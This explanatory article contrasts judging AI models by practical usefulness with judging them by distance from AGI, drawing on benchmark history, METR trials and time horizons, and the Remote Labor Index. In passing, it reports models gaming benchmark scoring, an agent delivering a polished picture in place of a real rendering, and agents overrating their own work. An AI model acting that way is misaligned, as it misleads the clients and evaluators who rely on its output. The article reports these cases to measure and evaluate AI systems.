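# How practical AI users and AGI-focused commentators disagree about what progress in AI models means

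## Two ways of judging a new AI model

When a company releases a new AI model, some people ask what work it can do for them. Others ask how much closer it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. AGI has no agreed definition or test.

The two questions can produce opposite verdicts on the same model, as they did with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Steve Newman's *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent* (2025), called it "a big usability win for everyday users" because it was faster, cheaper and easier to use than its predecessors. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) that, as far as he could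 tell, the only evidence Krishnan had offered for this was GPT-5. The two verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions. Wildeford's title, which described the model as "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people", covered both.

Practical users, as the term is used here, are people who judge a new model mainly by the useful work it can do for them now. Their judgments vary with their needs, so a model that drafts a good itinerary may be useless to an accountant. AGI-focused commentators judge a model mainly by what it shows about how far away AGI is, whether they expect AGI in three years or in fifty. They can try to judge this without ever using the product. Many people judge models in both ways.

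### Models, benchmarks and agents

The disagreement is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and models soon lose that label. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but by August 2025 Newman thought it had been mostly good for party tricks and simple questions.

People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real-world coding, GPT-4 Turbo (late 2023) solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. A programmer deciding whether to pay for GPT-5 and a forecaster extrapolating progress towards AGI can both use these scores. But the scores don't show how well GPT-5 will work on the programmer's own codebase, and the forecaster has to assume that success on the test carries over to other things. Melanie Mitchell,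 a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputed that kind of assumption in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), saying that a machine that does well on an exam written for humans cannot necessarily do what a human with a similar score could do.

An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to reach a goal. The developer Toran Bruce Richards built an early one, AutoGPT, shortly after GPT-4 came out. The user gave it a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next step. It made overcomplicated plans, repeated actions that had already failed and lost track of what it was doing. Agents matter to both questions because a reliable one could take over a whole job, and working independently towards long-term goals is a good part of what people mean by general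 intelligence.

### Four positions

A person can find current models useful or not, and can think they are on a path to general intelligence or not, which makes four possible positions. This division is crude because both judgements come in degrees, but it separates some views that are otherwise easily confused.

Zvi, who writes a long-running AI newsletter, answers yes to both. In a September 2025 post, Zvi called GPT-5's rollout botched and the model only an incremental improvement on OpenAI's previous best, but still "very much on trend", and considered AGI within years rather than decades a real possibility. Models were also doing a good deal of work by then. Zvi put AI's share at about 40% of all code generated and 20 to 25% of the code that goes into production. That was far short of the 90% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in March 2025 would be reached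 in three to six months.

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital went further in January 2026. Its *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and calls coding agents the first example. On this view, enough real-world impact counts as AGI, so answering the practical question also answers the AGI question. Sequoia acknowledges that this is an investor's functional definition, not a technical one. Investors also have a financial interest in the answer.

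Thane Ruthenis, who commented under Zvi's post, had spent some months trying the models in earnest, using OpenAI's o3 for mathematical research and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 for coding. Ruthenis found them useful and expected them to become more so if current trends held, but they fell below expectations on what Ruthenis called agency or "actual understanding". Ruthenis was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever", though Ruthenis allowed that such systems might become dangerous without being AGI.

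Little of this exchange concerns the data. Ruthenis called rapid progress in AI "indisputable". Zvi takes the continuing trend as evidence that AGI is getting closer. Ruthenis thinks that LLMs don't run the algorithms of a general intelligence, and that no amount of steady improvement on tests will settle whether they do. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, took a position between them. Nesov thought present models were "clearly non-AGI" because they cannot keep learning after training, but that fixing this might not require larger models, and that nobody knew how hard the fix would be. So "on the path" can mean that measured performance is improving, that the model is the right kind of system, or that a known list of missing parts is getting shorter, and people who use the phrase often don't specify which.

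Newman comes closest to the view that models are on the path but not yet useful. In the August 2025 post, Newman saw enormous progress since April 2024 and no sign of a slowdown, but concluded that "truly agentic AI" seemed farther off than before. Part of the evidence was AI Village, a project in which several leading models pursue goals on their own computers in public view. Told to complete as many games as possible in a week, GPT-5 played Minesweeper about as well as random guessing would, apparently because it could not see the board properly. It spent a day and a half of the five-day session on a score sheet, mostly trying to share it with the other agents. Newman still praised GPT-5 for writing whole programs on demand and did not consider it a dud. "Not yet useful" here means not yet able to work independently in the real world, an ability Newman thought was years away.

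Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between clean tests and messy real work is still a concern. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin counted it among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

It is harder to name anyone who holds the remaining position, that the models are neither useful nor on the path to AGI. Jasmine Sun (2025), in *agi (disambiguation)*, wrote that many of the strongest thinkers about society and politics "continue to believe that LLMs are buggy auto-complete", but did not name them. Zvi wrote the September post partly to answer a New York Times essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs. Marcus's doubts that AGI is near do not establish that he holds this position, because a critic can have such doubts without thinking the products worthless, as Ruthenis shows.

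| | On a path to general intelligence | Not on the path |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful now** | Zvi, September 2025 | Ruthenis, September 2025 |
| **Not yet useful** | Newman, August 2025 (as an independent agent) | The unnamed thinkers in Sun, 2025 |

Zvi and Ruthenis agree that the models are useful but disagree about AGI, so a practical user isn't necessarily an AGI sceptic. Still, how useful someone finds the models can affect their view of AGI. Dwarkesh Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to do small jobs for the Dwarkesh Podcast, such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and rated them five out of ten. He treated that result as evidence about AGI and moved his expected arrival date later. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term" and "explosively bullish in the long term".

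### Task programs and general intelligence before LLMs

AI researchers were arguing about a version of this disagreement long before people reviewed chatbots. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, observed in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971) that much research had gone into programs for particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems. He thought this work was worthwhile, but wanted researchers to also pay attention to a general artificial intelligence that could tackle any problem a human can.

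Most of the field went the other way. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early leaders, described a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were competent in only one area. He expected the emphasis to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools. In the abstract of a later lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many researchers to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI.

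Chess is the standard example of a task where a program's success can mislead people about general intelligence. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Allen Newell and colleagues writing in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They soon added that there might be a trick to chess that worked very well but explained little about human thought, just as the wheel explains little about the leg. IBM's Deep Blue supported that caution when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because general intelligence did not follow.

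The phrase "artificial general intelligence" made its first known appearance that same year in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the danger of arms races between countries with fully automated factories and armies. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The earliest known definition of AGI was therefore in large part a test of usefulness, though a far more demanding one than any customer would apply.

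Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and it was coined again. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to "strong AI", partly because that phrase implied that everyone else's work was weak, even though Deep Blue was strong at chess. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits the term jointly to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss.

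Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers adopted the new term to recover the field's original goal. Some of their colleagues took it as an insult. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, called it "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on narrow problems. She pointed out that many of the narrow problems, such as game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

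In a 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Nilsson took sample jobs from an American employment listing, including computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody could ever automate all of those, and he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of them. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the article's central passage.

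He also refined the test to measure whether machines can automate a job, rather than whether anyone has done so, partly because many jobs will disappear for other reasons. MIRI favoured the test as a working definition but noted that it is a little unfair, since no single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations.

Under Nilsson's test, a system that can do every job is as useful as a human workforce and has reached human level by definition, so the practical question and the AGI question become one. Until a system can do every job, the two questions remain separate. The fraction of jobs AI can do could rise for years through methods that will never be able to do the rest, and the score alone wouldn't be enough to tell. Nilsson seems to have seen his own field this way. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), list biology,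 medicine, aeronautics and business among the fields already using AI's tools, and then remark that "little work" was being done towards human-level AI. Ruthenis reached roughly the same verdict on LLMs seventeen years later.

### What people use the verdicts for

A firm deciding whether to buy access to a model needs to know whether the model is good enough at the firm's own tasks to justify the price. Whether it brings AGI closer doesn't matter for this year's purchase.

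The two ways of judging a model are harder to separate in long-term planning, because a ten-year plan depends on models that do not exist yet. The investor and podcaster Jason Calacanis predicted in 2025 that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030. Zvi objected that this could hardly come true without AGI or something beyond it, so nobody can plan around the prediction while also assuming that AGI is far away.

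Forecasters judge a new model by what it implies about AGI, although precise forecasts matter less than the amount of argument about them might suggest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, thought that people should act much the same whether the median forecast is six years or fifteen. He thought they should change their plans substantially if the chance of AI fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%.

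Governments need to judge models in both ways. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems, lists clear criteria for policymakers and regulators among the benefits of shared definitions. Mitchell warned in Scientific American that without shared definitions, the scope of a policy that mentions AGI can depend on how the reader defines the term. Krishnan's remark about GPT-5 also had consequences for policy. Zvi accepted that the release was evidence against AGI arriving within six months or perhaps a year, but he objected that people were using it to justify setting public policy as though AGI were certain to be decades away.

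## Judging a model by the work it does

Before a firm pays for a model, someone there usually tests it on a piece of the firm's own work, such as last month's invoices or a bug that nobody has managed to fix. That person asks whether the result is good enough, how long it takes to check, how much the model costs, how long it takes to finish, and how closely someone has to watch it. The verdict of "worth using for this" or "not yet" applies only to that job.

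Professional reviewers work in much the same way. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, reviewed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for the newsletter Every and listed where it replaced the older Fable and Opus models in their tests and where they were keeping the alternatives. They had called the first Fable the most powerful coding model they had tested, but they found it slow and hard to understand, and felt it was only for enthusiasts. Users may therefore choose a weaker model that is quicker to work with over the strongest one available.

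A small sum shows how success and checking trade off. Suppose that a job takes T minutes by hand, that checking the model's attempt takes c minutes, and that the attempt is good enough a fraction s of the time. When it isn't, the user does the job by hand after all. Trying the model first then saves sT − c minutes on average. For an hour-long job with a 15-minute check, the model starts to pay once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. If the check takes 45 minutes, it has to succeed more than three-quarters of the time. So the same model, with the same success rate, might be worth using to draw a chart, where mistakes show at a glance, and not worth using to draft a contract, where finding the mistakes means reading every clause. (The sum leaves out the damage from mistakes that the user misses, which for the contract could be the biggest item.)

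Even a perfect model saves only T − c as long as the user checks everything. Anthropic's own staff have run into this limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They have turned instead to building tools to see what the agents are doing and monitoring them, which the researchers call "meta-work".

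Cost can also rule out the best model. Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). The page recommends starting with the less expensive Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. Zvi gave similar advice in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), recommending Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks and saying it would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

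### Why usefulness comes in jumps

Models tend to improve gradually, but a user's verdict on whether a model is good enough for a particular job switches from no to yes. The switch is sharper for long jobs. If a job has 20 steps that all have to go right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the whole job is p²⁰.

| Success at each step | Whole job, with no correction | Whole job, if the agent catches four in five of its errors and retries once |
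|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 79% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.6% |

A model that improves from 95% to 99% on a benchmark of single steps gains four points. For someone who uses the model for a 20-step job without correcting its errors, that gain turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works.

A user who needs a whole 20-step job to come out right 95% of the time needs each step to succeed about 99.7% of the time, because 0.95 to the power of 1/20 is about 0.997. Such a user would reject both the 95% model and the later 99% model, and could reasonably report that nothing had changed. A forecaster watching the per-step score over the same period would have seen the error rate fall by a factor of five.

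In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison posted a passage about the "capability-reliability gap", in which a model may be able to do a task but not dependably enough to work without human supervision. The passage compares this to a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. According to the passage, the methods for improving reliability often depend on the application, so a better model may not close the gap by itself.

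The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently, but real failures often share a cause. When GPT-5 couldn't see the Minesweeper board properly in AI Village, for instance, the problem affected every move. In the extreme case, a 95% model gets every step right on 95% of jobs and fails throughout the rest, so it completes 95% of jobs rather than the 36% that independence implies. That is much better for the user, especially if the bad jobs are easy to recognise in advance. Errors can also spread, because a wrong figure in step three may spoil the steps that use it, making later steps less reliable than the early ones suggested.

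Error correction changes the result even more. The last column of the table assumes that the agent notices 80% of its failed steps, never mistakes a good step for a bad one, and has the same chance of success on a second try. Under those assumptions, the user who wants 95% overall needs each step to succeed about 98.8% of the time instead of 99.7%. An agent can therefore cross the threshold by getting better at noticing mistakes, without getting better at the steps themselves. That improvement might come from the model or from the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. Retrying helps much less when the agent can't see why it failed, as in Minesweeper.

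*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from June 2026, describes what crossing such a threshold is like for a user. The reviewer reported "a step change" in which Fable could help with things that earlier models had not been worth asking about at all. Nearly everything it pointed out in one draft was right, and the reviewer resumed developing a dormant browser extension. The review still gave four reasons not to use Fable for many jobs.

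### Timing people with and without AI

People are bad at judging whether AI saves them time on real work. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two randomised trials to measure this. The first ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took.

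METR found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers it studied could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns tools from early 2025. The gap of roughly 40 percentage points between belief and measurement still matters, because so much of the evidence on AI at work is self-reported.

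METR started the second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group of 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. Among the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI saved time.

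METR doesn't think these numbers are a good measure of the real effect, for several reasons. By late 2025, a growing share of developers stayed out of the study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore left out the tasks on which AI saves the most time. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to "no AI". Others had an agent running while they worked on something unrelated, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

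METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that its data provide only "very weak evidence" of how much larger the true speedup is. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, so dislike of working without AI was probably not the only reason people dropped out.

The people who refused paid work rather than do half of it without AI must value the tool, but they might value it because it makes the work more pleasant. One developer from the first trial, who was torn about coming back, explained, "I really like using AI!" People can like a tool for good reasons and still be wrong about how many hours it saves, as the first trial showed.

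A survey can include people and tasks that are missing from a trial. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about their AI use between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

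METR separated speed from value because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week. That is an enormous speedup, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, it adds little value. On this account, the threefold figure mostly reflects how much less time some tasks now take.

There are good reasons to discount the value figures as well:

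- Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial was under way in that same month and measured a slowdown. The two groups contained different people, and value is not the same thing as time, so the figures don't flatly contradict each other.
- METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR suspects, without much confidence, that they had its earlier findings in mind and corrected for them.
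- Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public output from two of them, and concluded that both were overstating it.
- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been keener to answer.

Company records provide evidence based on counts of work rather than opinions. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. But the tools weren't assigned at random, and employees may adopt a new tool just when they have more work suited to it, so the tools may not account for all of the increase. More code is also not necessarily more useful code, and Anthropic was studying its own product.

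A trial can show that AI changed how long tasks take, but only for tasks that people are willing to do both with and without AI, and there are fewer of those every year. A survey can cover nearly all tasks, but it measures what people believe about AI's effect. On this evidence, developers in 2026 probably get real gains from AI, but the size of those gains is very uncertain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi reported a later METR estimate, from November 2026, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate is for the whole company's research rather than one person's working day.

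### Would a client accept the result?

The trials and the survey all concern people working with AI. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to measure whether a client would accept an entire job done by AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. They include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The professionals took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $633.

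An AI agent gets the project's brief and files and has to complete the whole project without further help. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. It gives no partial credit, so a video rejected for one ruined scene counts the same as an empty file.

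In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. GPT-5 managed 1.7%. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The evaluators marked about 46% of the AI deliverables as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as having corrupted files, with some in more than one category. Some videos were far too short, for example eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested. Many agents could not check their own work, particularly when checking meant looking at a 3D building or playing a game. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data visualisation.

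The scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its release page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports 41.3% for the new model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The page also mentions software migrations that the company's engineers could not feasibly have completed otherwise.

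| Date | Best score in the published comparison | Model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| February 2026 | about 4% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Part of the early rise came from a better test setup. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, noted that the first agents had one hour for each project, on machines with little of the relevant software installed. By July the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent acting as a critic. The critic reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the working agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because the working agents were too optimistic about their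 own output. This applies the error correction in the last column of the arithmetic table to real projects. The better setup can't explain all of the rise, because Opus 4.5 also had more time and software than the first agents and scored only 4%.

An all-or-nothing score exaggerates gradual improvement, as a user's verdict does. If every RLI project were a chain of 20 independent steps, Fable 5.1's 17.9% would correspond to about 92% success at each step and Fable 5.2's 41.3% to about 96%. But longer projects don't behave like longer chains. In the July results, success did not fall as projects took humans longer, and if anything it rose slightly. For that reason the Center decided against giving the models a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished digital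 art or code in minutes that would have taken a person hours. On work this varied, whether a model lacks a necessary skill seems to matter more than the number of steps.

The July tests capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project. A client who spent the full $150 on each attempt, and would otherwise pay the average price of $633, would break even if about 24% of attempts were acceptable. Fable 5 fell short of that rate, and Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, is well above it, provided that it costs no more to run. For a project at the median price of $200, though, the client would need 75% of attempts to be acceptable. These calculations leave out the client's own time.

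The client also has to find out which attempts succeeded, which can be difficult. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator instead of a proper rendering. Its 3D model was crude, but only someone who opened the file would know. When the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while humans had passed 6.25%. The judge also gave Opus 4.8 more than double its score from the humans, although it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In the original study, the human evaluators needed only about 11 minutes for each project, but they could compare the work with the professional's version, which a real client wouldn't have.

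Brand and Burnham object more broadly that RLI's projects lean towards multimedia work, come with everything the worker needs, and involve no conversation with the client. They expect a high-scoring model to be really useful, but as an assistant to which people delegate separate tasks while spending more of their own day planning and checking. Whether AI seems able to do "real work" also depends heavily on the tasks chosen. When Brand and Burnham wrote in February 2026, the best score on RLI was 4%. On APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, it was 30%, and on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, models equalled or beat the human professional 74% of the time. The scoring rules differ, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable.

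A model that scores well on general capability may still fall short on an employer's own tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its own index of general capability.

Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, was much more impressed by the same model, Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) described asking it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. It worked out how the keyboard's software controlled the lights and wrote six playable games on the first try. When he asked it to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local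 governments for the newsletter.

Hong and Mollick don't necessarily disagree about the model. Hong asked whether it could meet a particular workplace's standard, while Mollick gave it open-ended challenges, some of which let it choose what to make. A user can check the keyboard games in a few minutes, but the only real test of the business is whether sales reps pay for it over the year.

### Where practical judgement goes wrong

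The best-known practitioner's complaint about AI progress is *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* (Valentine, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025 under the username lc. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, identified the writer as Dean Valentine, who had first published it on the blog of the security company ZeroPath. According to the post, Valentine and three friends started building a tool to find security holes in large codebases in June 2024. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought an immediate improvement, but Claude 3.6 brought only a minor improvement and 3.7 a smaller one. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference, even as benchmark scores kept climbing. Most of the other startup founders Valentine had talked to reported the same thing.

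Valentine suspected that AI companies were partly cheating by training on the answers to public tests. Another possibility was that benchmarks, like exams, consist of short, self-contained puzzles, while the job requires navigating a huge codebase and working out what its security is supposed to guarantee. Valentine also thought that models had learned to sound clever in conversation. When told to report only exploitable problems in live software, they kept listing speculative ones, which the overworked engineers who were supposed to use the tool had no time for.

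In the comments, a Google DeepMind employee said that the company took test contamination very seriously and had several defences against it, though some could slip through. The employee conceded that the company optimised for notable benchmarks, and thought that most of them no longer predicted usefulness well. Another developer working on the same security problem had seen the same pattern, but wasn't sure that the models were to blame. OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to need different prompts, which the developer's team had not yet seriously worked on, and a product tuned for one model can hide the strengths of the next.

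Valentine's practical judgement was careful, drawing on real tasks, an internal benchmark and many releases. But one security product and some conversations with other founders could not establish the conclusion that the reported gains did not reflect "economic usefulness or generality". The judgement also went out of date. After Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, a reader asked under the post whether things had changed. The reply was that they were "completely different", and that the vulnerabilities the company was finding with OpenAI's latest Codex models were "crazy". The reliability arithmetic would predict a long flat stretch followed by a sudden change, although one short reply doesn't show that reliability was the cause.

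Anyone who read the post in March 2025 and never checked for updates would still believe something its writer no longer does. The 19% slowdown in METR's first trial can mislead readers in the same way. A practical verdict on a model should state its date, and a user who tried a tool once and gave up has few occasions to test it again.

First impressions of a model can also mislead. Willison (2025) quoted Thane Ruthenis, the sceptic who found LLMs useful but not on a path to AGI, as saying that a better personality can easily sway a "vibe check" of how smart a model feels. Summaries from Deep Research, an AI tool for writing research reports, at first impressed Ruthenis as dense and intelligent. Most of them turned out to be "AI slop underneath", and the effect wore off.

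Finally, a user whose tasks the old model already does well can hardly notice a better one. If somebody asks a model five simple questions a day and it gets 99% of them right, it makes one mistake every 20 days. If the next model gets 99.9% right, it makes one every 200 days, and it would take months of careful record-keeping to tell the two apart. The same improvement raises the success rate on the 20-step job from 82% to 98%, but this user has no such job. The user can fairly say that the new model is no better for their own work, and Zvi said much the same of Fable 5.2 for everyday use.

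## Judging a model by its distance from general intelligence

An improvement that no current user would notice can still matter to someone estimating the distance to AGI. If the old model failed the hardest tasks in a test and the new one passes them, that is evidence about where the technology is heading, even if nobody has a use for those tasks yet.

People turn a release into this kind of evidence in two main ways. They can run the model on the same tasks as its predecessors, plot the result against the release date, and see whether it falls above or below the trend. Or they can pick something that people can do but earlier models could not, and check whether the new model can do it. In both cases, the result should change the estimated distance only to the extent that it is surprising. A forecaster who expected the best score to double by September has no reason to change their predicted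 date for AGI when it does. Zvi made this kind of judgement when he said that GPT-5 was "very much on trend".

### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that gets the most attention is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of task it can complete. Nathan Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* quotes the forecasters at the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

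METR first times people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Training a simple classifier takes people about 45 minutes. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest tasks, which is to write a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. That takes an expert 23 hours and 37 minutes.

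METR then runs each model six times on every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff also look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

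ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a task takes a person, in minutes, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. A higher α means a better model, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50%, log₂ t = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

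METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, quotes the 80% horizon from METR's report on the model as 25 minutes. These two figures determine the curve, with α at about 4.0 and β at about 0.56.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
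| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A forecaster can therefore say that GPT-5 handles tasks of over two hours, while a user who needs 95% success can say that it handles tasks of about four minutes. Both figures come from the same curve, read at different success rates. The top rows are less certain because they come from the formula rather than direct measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

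The headline number measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

A model can reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others of the same length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, an AI's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This consistency helps practical users because they can learn which tasks to give a model.

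### From one horizon to a trend

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The results for five of them show how far the estimates moved and how wide the confidence intervals remain.

| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | Interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
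| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

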